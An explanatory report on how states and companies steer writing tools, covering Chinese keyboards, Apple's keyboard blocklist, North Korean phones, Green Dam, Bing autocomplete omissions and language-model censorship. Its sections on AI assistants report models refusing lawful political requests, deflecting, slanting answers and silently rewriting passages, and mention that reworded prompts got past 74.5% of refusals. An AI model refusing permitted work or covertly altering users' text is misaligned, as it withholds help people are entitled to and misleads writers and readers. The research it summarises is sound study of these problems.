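# State control of writing tools, from keyboards and autocomplete to AI writing assistants

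## Where a state can intervene between a writer and a text

A writing tool is software that helps someone produce or send text, such as a phone keyboard, autocomplete, a word processor, a messaging app, or an assistant built on a language model, which can draft or rewrite whole passages. All of these tools can treat some words differently from others, and some governments care strongly about which words. Chinese law requires companies to filter political content, and researchers and users have found such filters in Chinese messaging apps, translation apps and office software. A North Korean smartphone replaces the word for South Korea as the user types it. But companies also keep word lists for their own reasons, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a government ordered a list or a cautious company drew it up.

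Steering means making a writing tool favour or disfavour certain political content. The government that would normally enforce safeguards against steering may be the one doing it. Protection then depends largely on what writers and outside researchers can detect without official help, which varies a lot between tools.

### From keystroke to reader

Take a writer in China who wants to send a friend this sentence: "Come to the square on Saturday to protest and remember June Fourth." (June Fourth is the usual Chinese name for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.)

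No keyboard has room for tens of thousands of Chinese characters, so the writer needs an input method editor (IME), software that turns keystrokes into characters. According to Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, nearly 76% of keyboard users in mainland China type in pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters. Mona Wang, one of the group's researchers, writes in *How ubiquitous keyboard software puts hundreds of millions of Chinese users* that one spelling can match dozens or even hundreds of characters. The IME therefore shows a candidate list from which the writer picks.

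A state that controls the candidate list can remove "June Fourth" from it. This is omission, which means leaving a word or idea out of the suggestions while still allowing the user to type it, in this case by entering the characters for "six" and "four" one at a time. A writer looking for the term will notice that it is missing, though the omission looks a lot like the result of a poor dictionary, and someone only browsing the candidates probably won't notice.

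The next stage is prediction, in which the keyboard offers words that the writer has not started to type. A language model learns from a large body of text to give every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. A keyboard displays the few most probable words, while a chatbot picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the passage is complete. (Many models predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) Predictive keyboards and chatbots are closely related. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple was moving iPhone autocorrect to a transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT.

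Suppose an autocomplete model gives "protest" a 30% probability and "meet" 20% as the next word after "Come to the square on Saturday to". If a filter deletes "protest" before the suggestions appear, the writer sees "meet" first, and nothing shows that a word was removed. Training the model on text from which censors had already removed most mentions of protests could produce the same suggestions without a filter.

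The iPhone keyboard is an example of omission. Derik Kauffman, an independent researcher, decoded a hidden list of phrases from the keyboard's data files and published it in November 2026 on the website Swipeblocked. "Tibetan independence" is on the English list, so the keyboard never predicts it. In Chinese, the keyboard still offers "June Fourth" when the user types it in pinyin, but suggests nothing to follow it once the user picks it.

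Substitution goes further and replaces what the user typed with another word. It is easy to miss because autocorrect routinely makes harmless replacements. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, entering a space or punctuation accepts a highlighted suggestion, so a writer can accept a change just by continuing to type. Kauffman's list also affects swipe typing, in which the user slides a finger across the letters. When Reuters tried some of the phrases, "United Ireland" often came out as "United Iceland", according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*. An attentive writer would notice the change but would most likely attribute it to an inaccurate swipe.

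Once the sentence is in a document, the software that stores the document can lock it. Locking is a form of blocking, which means stopping a text from being typed, saved, opened or delivered. In July 2022 a Chinese novelist complained that WPS Office, a Chinese office suite, had locked her out of her own draft of more than a million words, according to Global Voices' *A Chinese office platform confirms that users’ files on its cloud server* (2022). ThePrint quotes the notice she saw: "This document may contain forbidden content. Access has been suspended."

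Blocking a message at the point of delivery can be much harder to notice. WeChat, China's main messaging app, has used filters on its servers to check messages from accounts registered to mainland phone numbers. A message containing "human rights lawyer" could get through, but one that also named a particular detained lawyer did not arrive, even though the sender's screen showed it as sent. Our writer would find out only if the friend failed to turn up and the two later compared phones.

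If the friend reads another language, the sentence may also pass through a translation service. The 2024 paper *Lost in Translation* reports 11,634 censorship rules across five such services available in China, according to Lantern's summary. All five dropped content automatically, and only Alibaba's displayed any notification. People mostly use these services because they can't read the other language, so they would struggle to notice a missing clause.

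The last possibility is rewriting, in which an AI writing assistant hands back a passage whose political meaning has changed. The writer asks it to polish the sentence, and it returns "Enjoy a peaceful Saturday in the square." A writer would catch that in one sentence but might well miss it in ten pages. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) documented a similar case in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, when they asked language models to repeat passages from Wikipedia. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, responded to a passage on Taiwan by writing that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China".

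How common this is remains unclear. *R1dacted* (2025) found no censorship when DeepSeek's R1 model was told to summarise or translate 1,965 Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek was asked directly about 646 politically sensitive topics, only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, but many of the other answers left out material that appeared in the model's own written reasoning or added phrasing typical of state media. The evidence that models slant their answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they alter text a user has already written.

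An assistant can also decline to help. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls open refusal "hard censorship" and the silent omission of a viewpoint "soft censorship". A refusal is closer to a visible omission than to blocking, since the writer can still compose the sentence unaided. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals with matched requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Asked in English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. The models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese, against about 2% in English. A writer is less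 likely to recognise a deflection as political, because it can pass for an unhelpful answer.

Surveillance means reading what someone writes, and it can happen without steering. Citizen Lab's *Asia Pacific* page summarises tests of cloud-based pinyin keyboards from nine vendors. Keyboards from eight of them had flaws that could expose everything a user typed as it travelled over the network, which put up to a billion people at risk. Those flaws didn't alter anyone's candidate list. Surveillance and steering often occur together because server-side filtering runs on the company's computers, so the company must first receive the text. Client-side filtering runs on the user's own device and can steer a writer without sending anything over the network.

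### Why writing differs from reading

Most censorship of what people read acts on text that already exists. When a censor deletes a post or blocks a website, other people may have copies or notice that it is gone. A state that controls a writing tool can intervene before publication, in private drafts, so a sentence may never exist in the form its writer would have chosen. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas a refusal is seen only by the user who receives it. They add that limits on assistance affect ordinary tasks, such as drafting and translating, that social media moderation never touched.

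The result also goes out under the writer's name. If the keyboard replaces "protest" with "meet", the friend reads an invitation to a meeting and has no reason to suspect that anyone else chose the word. Hundreds of millions of people now draft or refine text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Autocomplete may also influence the writer. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes it as a form of agenda-setting that affects what people think about as well as how they phrase it.

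Steering through writing tools mostly works on people who are in a hurry or have no strong preference between two words, and most typing is probably done that way. A determined writer can usually get round it. Typing letter by letter always bypasses Apple's list, and in a separate test by Liu and colleagues, an automated search for alternative wordings got the Chinese-developed models to comply with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. Kauffman called Apple's list "a very light-touch form of censorship" but argued that it still matters at Apple's scale.

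### Four sources of steering

A word can be missing for quite different reasons, and what a user can do about it depends on the reason. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* points out that someone who dislikes a platform's content policy can switch platforms, while someone who dislikes a country's censorship laws may have to leave the country.

A legal order is the easiest cause to establish in general, but it is often hard to establish in a particular case. The best evidence is a published rule. According to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), the interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or government authority. The measures prove that providers have a duty, but they contain no list of words, so they don't prove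 that an official wanted a particular word removed. Proving that requires a leaked instruction or the company's admission that it received one.

Kingsoft, which makes WPS, first denied the novelist's allegations and then defended itself by citing China's Cybersecurity Law, according to The Diplomat (2022). Caixin's *Kingsoft Word Processor Scandal Raises Awkward Questions for Cloud Firms* (2022) reports that the company said it had suspended the file because it suspected a violation of the law. These statements show that Kingsoft could inspect and lock the file, but not that any official had asked about her novel.

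Governments can also influence writing tools without issuing an order, through informal pressure or by attaching conditions to market access. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the US federal government would contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". A company can still sell other models to other customers, but it loses a very large customer. Written contract terms, letters from officials and testimony from employees are good evidence of this sort of steering. Timing is much weaker evidence. Dai and colleagues observed that OpenAI's GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September 2025, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the drugs. They present this as a lead for further investigation, which seems right because nothing in the refusals connects them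 to the bill.

A company may also anticipate the state, guessing what officials want and filtering broadly to be safe. This may leave no written record, so the main evidence comes from comparing the filters of companies that work under the same law. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) collected more than 60,000 censorship rules from search platforms in China and found that the platforms differed considerably. Microsoft's Bing had fewer rules than its Chinese rival Baidu, but its political rules were broader and affected more results. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app* reported that the speech-technology company removed "Tiananmen" and "Xi Jinping" from the app's results, while Baidu's translation app showed no similar restrictions. If every company worked from one central list, the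 filters should match much more closely than this, although officials could be giving different companies different private instructions.

Finally, a company may steer for its own commercial or political reasons, and a public statement from whoever is in charge can settle whether it did. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot. Apple's reasons for its list are harder to establish. There is no serious doubt that the list exists, because Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, recovered it independently and got a near-perfect match. Apple told Reuters that its keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, which covers the slurs and drug terms that make up most of the list, but it did not explain the political entries.

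Some of those entries look like deference to a government. In Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, the list includes the name of Taiwan's Nationalist party but not that of the Chinese Communist Party. Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000 words and phrases* (2026) reports Russian entries about Putin and about deploying troops. Other entries look more like carelessness. *iPhone 鍵盤建議與滑動輸入排除的詞組清單* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the findings, reports that the keyboard did not suggest "President Trump" or "President Bush" from 2022 until iOS 26.3. It seems unlikely that any government wanted both blocked. Kauffman cautions that a phrase's presence on the list does not show why Apple added it. Apple may have made a deliberate editorial choice, anticipated what a government would want, or been careless, and the explanation may differ between entries.

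A language model can also pick up a restriction that nobody at the company chose. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) warns that training on censored websites or encyclopedias can unintentionally pass the censorship on to the model. This makes it hard to identify the cause of a pattern in a model's behaviour. In July 2026, WCBI's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) relayed an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The US-developed models that Liu and colleagues tested showed a milder version of this gap, refusing about 23% of requests set in China and none of the matched requests set in a foreign democracy. Training data could explain both results, but so could caution about foreign law or safety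 training that reacts to subjects that look sensitive. Liu and colleagues say they cannot separate such causes with their experiment.

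## Keyboards, autocorrect and filters on the device

### North Korean smartphones

North Korean law requires software that changes people's words. In January 2023 the country's parliament adopted a law against South Korean ways of speaking and writing, which the law calls "the puppet language". Article 30, in the unofficial translation in Daily NK's *The Pyongyang Cultural Language Protection Act* (2023), obliges organisations and citizens to install state-designated "puppet language scrubbing programs" on their phones, computers and servers. A citizen who uses a device without one faces a fine of 100,000 to 150,000 won, an organisation faces a fine ten times as large, and repeat offenders face at least three months of labour.

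Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet with anonymous sources inside North Korea, obtained and published the leaked text. South Korea's unification ministry told ASIAPRESS (2023), which also has reporting partners in North Korea, that the South Korean government had obtained the same document. This is decent corroboration, though the ministry did not say where its copy came from.

Daily NK smuggled a phone out of North Korea in late 2024, and the BBC examined it in 2025. When someone enters the South Korean variant of a word, the phone replaces it with the North Korean equivalent, according to the BBC's *North and South Korea are in an underground war*. Fortune's *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) gives examples from the BBC's findings. The phone changes "oppa", which literally means older brother but is also South Korean slang for a boyfriend,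 to "comrade" and displays a warning: "This word can only be used to describe your siblings." It changes the word for South Korea to "puppet state". The Asia Business Daily's *If You Use "South Korean Language," Your Phone Camera Clicks* translates the replacement as "puppet region" and adds that the correction works in both documents and messaging apps.

The warning matches the law closely. Article 19 forbids young people to call anyone outside the family "oppa" and prescribes two words for "comrade" instead, though members of the Korean Children's Union may still use "oppa". The software presumably can't tell who a message is for, so a woman writing to her own brother would probably get the same correction. The Asia Business Daily reports second-hand that the feature is the program the law requires, and the close match makes this very likely right. It is unknown who drew up the word list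 or how long it is, since the published accounts give only a handful of examples.

This version explains the substitution to the writer, so it also teaches the rule, whereas most substitution works best when the writer doesn't notice it. Users have a reason to put up with it, because Article 58 sets a minimum of six years of labour and a maximum of death for sending messages in the puppet language. The authorities also check by hand. ASIAPRESS's partners reported that police were investigating the language of text messages as well as speech. Kang Gyuri, who fled by boat in late 2023, told the BBC that patrols had confiscated her phone and read her messages for South Korean terms. Someone who expects such a search may even welcome a keyboard that removes the incriminating word.

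The phone also takes screenshots. In Nolan's account of the BBC's findings, it takes one every five minutes and saves it in a file that the user can see but not open. Android Authority's *YouTuber exposes the most censored and surveilled Android phones in the world* (2025) reports a screenshot each time the user opens an app. The phone model or software version may explain the difference. According to 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026), an app called Trace Viewer takes the screenshots, and users can see when and in which app it took each one, but cannot view or delete it. It is unclear how the authorities use the screenshots. Even if nobody looks at most of them, they can capture a draft that the user never sends, so a user who knows about them has a reason not to write it.

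#### How many phones the evidence rests on

The BBC's account is based on one phone. In November 2025 Arun Maini, who runs the YouTube channel Mrwhosetheboss, tested two phones, the budget Haeyang 701 and the flagship Samtaesung 8. Daily NK supplied both, according to Evertiq's *Wait, North Korea has its own smartphone?* (2025). Android Authority's summary of the video describes the same replacement of "South Korea" by "puppet state", and adds that other names for the country turned into asterisks. The Wall Street Journal has also examined a smuggled phone, according to To Vima's *We Tested a Smartphone Smuggled From North Korea*. The reports describe four phones, at least three of which trace back to Daily NK, but some may be the same handset, so the number of separate devices is between two and four.

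That is a small sample for a country where 38 North counts at least 24 smartphone brands. Chinese manufacturers appear to make all the handsets, but each North Korean brand installs the operating system and apps, so the software could differ between brands. Given the law, word replacement is likely widespread, but nobody outside the country can say what share of phones has it.

A North Korean user can't easily switch to another keyboard. The phones run a modified version of Android that accepts only apps and files carrying the government's digital signature, and people get new apps at hundreds of official exchange centres. An anonymous source told Daily NK that the government had ordered everyone to install a new operating system by the end of 2023, partly to stop people tampering with their phones, and would start confiscating phones without it on 1 January. The source did not mention word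 replacement. It is also unclear whether a deliberate misspelling gets past the filter, and trying one would be much riskier for a North Korean than for a YouTuber.

### Green Dam

China had tried to put a text filter on personal computers fourteen years earlier. On 19 May 2009 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told computer makers that new PCs sold after 1 July had to come with a program called Green Dam Youth Escort, according to *China's Green Dam*, a review by the internet-filtering research group OpenNet Initiative. The stated aim was to protect children from harmful material. Manufacturers had to report how many computers they shipped with the program, but the notice listed no penalties. It also left some doubt about whether the software had to be on the hard drive or could come on a disc in the box.

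The state certainly ordered the product, but it is unclear whether it also ordered the political word list. The developer, Jinhui, compiled the list of banned websites and said that it focused on pornography and had no reason to add anything else. Tests of the program soon contradicted this, but they could not show whether an official had supplied the political terms or Jinhui had added them unprompted.

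#### How it read what people typed

In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009), Wolchok, Yao and Halderman of the University of Michigan examined version 3.17 of Green Dam, a filter that ran on the user's computer. It hooked into the parts of Windows that handle network traffic and on-screen windows, which let it read text that people typed into other programs. It compared the contents of text fields with banned terms stored in three files. A fourth file, FalunWord.lib, appeared to hold words for a more sophisticated method that analysed sentences. (Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China bans.) When Green Dam found a match, it forced the whole program to close and displayed an error image.

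OpenNet Initiative tested this in Notepad and WordPad, the simple text editors that come with Windows. Typing "falundafa.org", the address of a Falun Gong website, closed the editor immediately or within a few seconds, which could presumably destroy unsaved work. Writers also had little chance to find out why. In the browser, the warning stayed on the screen for less than a second before everything closed.

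A filter that reads everything on the screen can block far more than intended, as one bug in Green Dam shows. If a user visited epochtimes.com, a news site that Green Dam blocked, the browser closed but kept the address in its history. The next time the user typed "e" in the address bar, autocomplete suggested epochtimes.com, Green Dam detected it, and the browser closed again. A single visit could in effect block every address beginning with that letter. The researchers thought it very unlikely that most people would connect the later closure to the original visit, particularly if someone else in the household had made it.

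#### How political the lists were

The Michigan team could read the word lists because Green Dam scrambled them without a secret key, so anyone who worked out the method could reverse it. The lists contained both obscenities and political phrases, but the team did not publish a count of each. The University of New Mexico's *Censorship Analysis* provides the keywords from the later version 3.18, so someone could count them, but a reliable percentage would require classifying the entries and explaining the borderline cases.

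The government had promoted Green Dam as protection for children. The program had separate settings for categories such as pornography and drugs, plus a box labelled "language processing", which was on by default. OpenNet Initiative found that this box controlled the blocking of political and religious content, and that its description did not make this clear to users. An update in June 2009 removed most of the other categories, after which the program blocked almost nothing except political and religious content. With the updated version, the researchers could open every result on the first page of a Google search for "sex", while the political filter worked much as before.

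The OpenNet Initiative thought this was probably a mistake, and the Michigan analysis supports that view. Jinhui had apparently copied several of its website blacklists from CyberSitter, an American filtering program, and the June update disabled those lists. The pornography filter may have stopped working largely because the company was removing copied material. Still, the update showed that the political filter was a separate component that could run without the rest.

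#### Security holes and the retreat

Wolchok and colleagues found two serious security flaws in Green Dam in less than twelve hours of testing. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for each web address it checked, so a malicious website could use a longer address to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the computer. The second flaw was in how the program read updates to its filter lists. The updates were not encrypted, so an attacker could impersonate Jinhui's server and send a harmful file.

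Jinhui quietly patched the first flaw within days. The patched program checked the length of the address and of each accompanying piece of data separately, but still allowed their total length to exceed the available memory. The Michigan team found this remaining flaw in just over an hour. Such a filter must inspect everything that arrives from the internet, so each error is exposed to every website the user visits. If the mandate had gone ahead, every new PC in the country could have had the same flaws.

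The update system was a political risk too. It could add new banned words without telling the user. Green Dam also already kept a local log of the keywords that had triggered it. The OpenNet Initiative saw no evidence that the program sent this log anywhere, but pointed out that small changes delivered by update could turn the program into a tool for monitoring communications.

The ministry postponed the requirement on 30 June 2009, the day before it was due to start, and in August the minister said that installation would be voluntary on home computers, though not in schools and internet cafés. Many schools already had the program, and Jinhui reported that it was installed on 518,000 school computers. It is hard to say how much the technical findings contributed to the retreat, because Chinese users, foreign computer makers and the US government had also objected, and any of them might have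 been enough.

Outsiders could make these findings without help from anyone in government, though. Green Dam was a free download, and a filter that runs on the user's device must include its word list, even if the list is scrambled. Kauffman could decode Apple's keyboard list because it was also stored on the device. North Korea has made this kind of inspection far harder by controlling the devices, so someone must smuggle a phone out of the country before outsiders can test it.

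### How a Chinese keyboard chooses its candidates

Green Dam read text after the writer had entered it. An input method acts earlier, because a person writing in Chinese normally has to pick each word from its list of candidates. Filtering that list for political content could therefore affect a great deal of writing without closing a program or displaying a warning.

Take the letters "liusi", which a writer might type for "June Fourth". The software first divides them into syllables, here "liu" and "si". It then looks up the words and character combinations with that pronunciation. Besides "June Fourth", these include "willow twigs" and various personal names. Finally it ranks them, and a standard way to do this is to estimate how probable each candidate is, given the letters and the words before them:

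P(candidate | letters, context) ∝ P(letters | candidate) × P(candidate | context)

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone who wanted this candidate would have pressed these keys. It is high if the keys spell the candidate correctly and low if they would have to include a typing error. The second factor comes from a language model and measures how well the candidate fits the preceding text. Since all the correctly spelled candidates score about the same on the first factor, their ranking depends mostly on the language model. Many input methods also move a word up the list once the user has chosen it a few times.

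Suppose, with invented numbers, that "June Fourth" scores 0.60, a personal name 0.25 and "willow twigs" 0.15. If the keyboard's maker deletes "June Fourth" from the dictionary, the name moves into first place. The maker could instead keep the word and divide its score by 100. "June Fourth" then scores 0.006 and drops to the bottom of the three, or onto a later page if there are dozens of other candidates. The maker could also stop the software from learning the word when a user assembles it from single characters, so the user has to assemble it again every time.

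The second method would be particularly hard to prove, because rare words rank low anyway and two uncensored keyboards trained on different text will rank the same word differently. A tester would have to compare political terms with ordinary words of similar frequency, on a fresh installation with no typing history, and preferably across several companies' keyboards.

#### Why the keystrokes go to a server

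A phone can store only a limited dictionary and a fairly small model, which handle new slang, names in the news and long phrases poorly, so many Chinese keyboards offer cloud suggestions. The keyboard sends the typed letters to the company's server, where a larger and more up-to-date system finds better candidates and sends them back. This has to happen while the person is typing, so the letters leave the phone before the writer has finished the sentence or decided to send it.

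In 2023 Citizen Lab examined Sogou, one of the most widely used of these keyboards, and found that a flaw in its home-made encryption let someone watching the network recover what users typed. In 2024 the group examined keyboards from nine vendors, including Baidu, Samsung and Xiaomi, and found similar flaws in all but Huawei's. The well-known remedy is to use standard, well-tested encryption instead of a home-made scheme. Most of the vendors fixed their keyboards after the researchers contacted them.

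These studies examined exposed keystrokes and did not test whether any keyboard removed political words from its suggestions or ranked them lower. Fixing the flaws with good encryption keeps strangers on the network from reading the keystrokes, but the company must still read them to suggest words, and a government may be able to demand them from the company. A keyboard that works entirely offline avoids this exposure, although its built-in dictionary could still leave words out.

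#### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured political suppression in the candidate lists of the major Chinese input methods. This is surprising, given the many careful studies of Chinese search engines and messaging apps. The closest work is Kauffman's on Apple's list, but it mostly concerns predictions and swipe typing.

There are reasons to suspect that some keyboards filter political words. At least two of the nine vendors, iFlytek and Tencent, which owns both Sogou and WeChat, have filtered such words in other products. China has also had rules since 2023 on how software uses the Chinese language. But a company may filter one product and not another, and the rules don't show which words, if any, a keyboard leaves out.

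Companies also have reasons not to filter their keyboards. Censors, police officers and state journalists need to type the names of banned subjects too, and a keyboard that couldn't produce them would frustrate some important customers. If the messaging app already blocks the finished message, filtering the keyboard's candidate words adds little. Companies therefore seem less likely to filter common terms heavily than to quietly omit some terms from the suggestions, which few people would complain about, but this is a guess based on incentives and would need testing.

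Cloud suggestions would make such a test harder to trust. Researchers can extract and search a dictionary stored on the phone, as they did with Green Dam's files, but suggestions from a server have no such file on the device. The company can change these suggestions overnight or vary them by region and account, so a tester in Toronto might see a complete list while a writer in Beijing does not.

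## Search autocomplete that leaves out political names

Search suggestions come from a company's server, but researchers can test them by typing in many names and recording what appears. Citizen Lab did this in December 2021 and found that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, left out the names of Chinese leaders and dissidents, even for users in the United States.

### How a search engine chooses its suggestions

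A search engine keeps a log of past queries and gives each one a score, based mainly on how often people have searched for it. When a user types a few letters, it finds the logged queries that match and shows those with the highest scores. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (2020), which describes eBay's system, reports that suggesting the most popular queries works well in practice. Google also considers the user's language, location and past searches, and sudden rises in interest. According to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025), Bing also uses language-generation software trained on queries, so some of its suggestions may be phrases that nobody has searched for.

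The company then filters the matches. Google bars predictions that someone could read as a position for or against a politician or party, or as a claim about the integrity of an election. Staff who remove a prediction also remove close variants. Google acknowledged in 2020 that its systems filter predictions containing people's names especially strictly and may drop harmless ones. Microsoft describes a mix of automatic and manual filtering but gives no word list. Filtering at both companies counts as omission because it affects only the suggestions.

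A missing name therefore proves little by itself. Perhaps few people have searched for it, or a more famous person with a similar name displaces it, as happens to the actor Gordon Ramsey because of the chef Gordon Ramsay. Suggestions also vary between countries. For *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2024), Pradel, Haak and colleagues collected more than 46 million suggestions that Google showed in ten countries for 793 politicians. In June 2019, after Angela Merkel had trembled visibly at a public event, suggestions about her health appeared in Germany and France but not in Portugal, probably because fewer people there were searching for the story.

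Filters also go wrong. In 2024 Google's autocomplete offered no predictions about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and it also failed for searches about several past presidents, including Barack Obama. According to Search Engine Journal, Google blamed the first problem on outdated protections against political violence and the second on a bug.

### The Bing test

In Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), Jeffrey Knockel and Lotus Ruan tried to rule out such explanations by testing 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in simplified Chinese characters. They took the names from Wikipedia articles about people that had at least 1,000 views in September 2021.

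For each name, the researchers sent Bing three queries: the name without its last letter, the full name, and the full name followed by a space. If none of the suggestions contained the name, they looked up how often people in that region had searched for it on Bing. They counted the name as censored if it had at least 35 searches in six months. Most of the missing names fell below this threshold, and Bing had probably left them out because so few people searched for them.

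Knockel and Ruan chose the threshold of 35 by eye. Names above it tended to fall into recognisable groups, such as pornography or Chinese politics, while names below it mostly did not. Choosing it this way risks building the expected pattern into the result, so it matters that they later applied the same threshold to a comparison group.

They ran the test from 10 to 17 December 2021, using a machine in Toronto and a server in Shaoxing, in eastern China. From Toronto they could set Bing to the American, Canadian or mainland Chinese region. From a Chinese connection, Bing allows only the Chinese one. These are the main results:

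| Bing setting | Missing names in Chinese characters | Of these, politically sensitive in China | Missing names in English letters | Of these, politically sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (international version), tested from China | 142 | 110 | 162 | 8 |
| United States, in English | 32 | 30 | 641 | 11 |
| United States, in simplified Chinese | 33 | 5 | 623 | 4 |
| Canada, in English | 39 | 30 | 452 | 1 |
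| Canada, in simplified Chinese | 47 | 39 | 575 | 3 |

The totals can't show which country had the heaviest filter, because a region with more Bing users has more names that clear the threshold. (Another of the study's tables gives the American total as 653 instead of 641, without explaining the difference.)

Most of the missing names in English letters, including 433 of the 641 in the American setting, belonged to people associated with pornography or nudity. A filter on swear words seems to have accidentally removed most of another 160, including Dick Cheney and Dick Van Dyke. The 11 political names included Xi Jinping, the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and "Tank Man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989.

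The missing names in Chinese characters were mainly political. In the American setting, the ten most searched of them all belonged to senior Chinese politicians. The most searched was Zhang Gaoli, a former vice premier. The tennis player Peng Shuai had accused him of sexual assault a month earlier, so Bing was leaving out his name just when many people wanted to read about him.

### Comparing the result with chance

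Bing users may simply search for a lot of Chinese politicians, in which case random failures would hit many of them. To check this, Knockel and Ruan drew 120 names at random from the equally popular ones that Bing did suggest. This is their comparison for Chinese characters in the American English setting:

| | Missing | Suggested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive in China | 30 | 11 | 41 |
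| Other | 2 | 109 | 111 |
| Total | 32 | 120 | 152 |

Suppose the omissions had nothing to do with politics. The 32 missing names would then be like a blind draw from all 152, of which 41 are political, and one would expect 32 × 41/152, or about 8.6, political names among them. There were 30. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of drawing at least 30 by chance:

p = [C(41,30) × C(111,2) + C(41,31) × C(111,1) + C(41,32) × C(111,0)] / C(152,32) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰

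Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k names from n. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this result, and the choice of threshold is very unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and 9%.

Of the names in Chinese characters missing from Bing's suggestions, 93.8% were politically sensitive. Vice misread this figure, reporting that Bing censored 93.8% of the politically sensitive names. Bing suggested many sensitive names, including the 11 in the comparison group.

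The evidence of political filtering is weaker for names in English letters. Of the 641 missing names, 11 were politically sensitive in China, and chance alone would produce about 10 (p = 0.41). But this comparison mixes Chinese politicians with hundreds of pornographic performers, whose names Bing seems to remove for a different reason, so a small political filter would be hard to detect.

Knockel and Ruan therefore looked at pinyin names alone, which also let them check whether Bing was just bad at handling Chinese names. All eight missing pinyin names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120 that Bing did suggest. By chance, an average of 1.6 of the eight would be sensitive, and the probability that all eight would be is about one in a million. The sample of missing names is small, and the researchers apparently chose this comparison after seeing which names were missing.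 Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why Bing would fail on exactly these names.

### How the filter worked and where else it appeared

With Bing set to the United States, typing "xi" brought up eight suggestions, none of them about Xi Jinping. Adding a space after "xi" made the list disappear. Knockel and Ruan think that Bing fetched more than eight matches, deleted any that fitted a banned pattern and displayed up to eight of the rest. After "xi" there were enough other matches to fill the list, but once the user added the space, every match Bing fetched contained the banned name. The pattern missed some forms of the name, so Bing would suggest "xi jinping's" but not "xi jinping".

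Bing's autocomplete had a similar, unexplained fault with Hillary Clinton's name. It suggested "hillary clinton-age" but not "hillary clinton age". Between October 2021 and April 2022, people searched for the hyphenated version 13,710 times and the unhyphenated one 10,212 times. Hardly anyone would type that hyphen, so thousands of people must have clicked on the suggestion, though many of them may have wanted to know her age anyway.

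Suggestions that remain after filtering can be political too. In China, typing "Falun Gong" in Chinese characters into Bing brought up "Falun Gong dangers" and "When was the Falun Gong cult banned?" In December 2021 the Chinese government made Microsoft switch off Bing's suggestions in China for 30 days. Bing's data on these phrases are erratic, but they include no searches for them during the four weeks of the shutdown. Presumably, most people who searched for these phrases at other times were clicking on Bing's suggestions.

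The omissions also reached people who never visited Bing's website. The Windows Start menu, which many people use to find programs and files on their computers, displays Bing suggestions. When Knockel and Ruan set the Windows region to the United States, typing "xi j" produced no suggestions, but typing it with the region set to Canada did. Microsoft's Edge browser had similar gaps.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy protections, gets suggestions from Bing and passed on Bing's omissions, apparently without knowing it. It offered no suggestions for "xi" followed by a space. DuckDuckGo told Vice that it does not actively censor anything unless the law requires it, that it has no assets in China, and that China has blocked it since 2014.

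### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a misconfiguration that may have hidden some valid suggestions from a small number of users. It said it could not reproduce the other examples, and that a missing suggestion does not mean it was blocked. This is true of any single name, but it doesn't explain why the missing names were so often Chinese politicians. Microsoft did not answer when Vice asked about this pattern.

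Knockel welcomed the fix but replied that Bing's omissions fluctuate in both directions, and that Citizen Lab knew of no change in the overall tendency. On 18 May 2022, the day after Microsoft replied to Citizen Lab, the researchers tested all 366 dates of the year, written out in words such as "january first". In the American setting, the only date Bing failed to suggest was "june fourth". A fault that hit one date at random would have had a 1 in 366 chance of hitting this one. The results in the Canadian setting were less clear, because one of the three queries for 4 June failed but so did one for 24 July, a date with no known political significance.

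### Where the omissions came from

Knockel and Ruan compared Bing's suggestions for political names across 41 regional settings. The American suggestions were closer to those in Bing's Chinese versions than to those for Canada or Britain, which points to a shared source of data.

The omissions very probably came from the filter that Microsoft runs to comply with Chinese law. Chinese censors filter leaders' names partly to keep unflattering suggestions away from them, whereas an American company would have little reason of its own to hide a retired vice premier. If searches in China feed the American suggestions, the missing dissidents might be explained by people there searching less for banned names, but those people have no reason to avoid searching for Xi Jinping.

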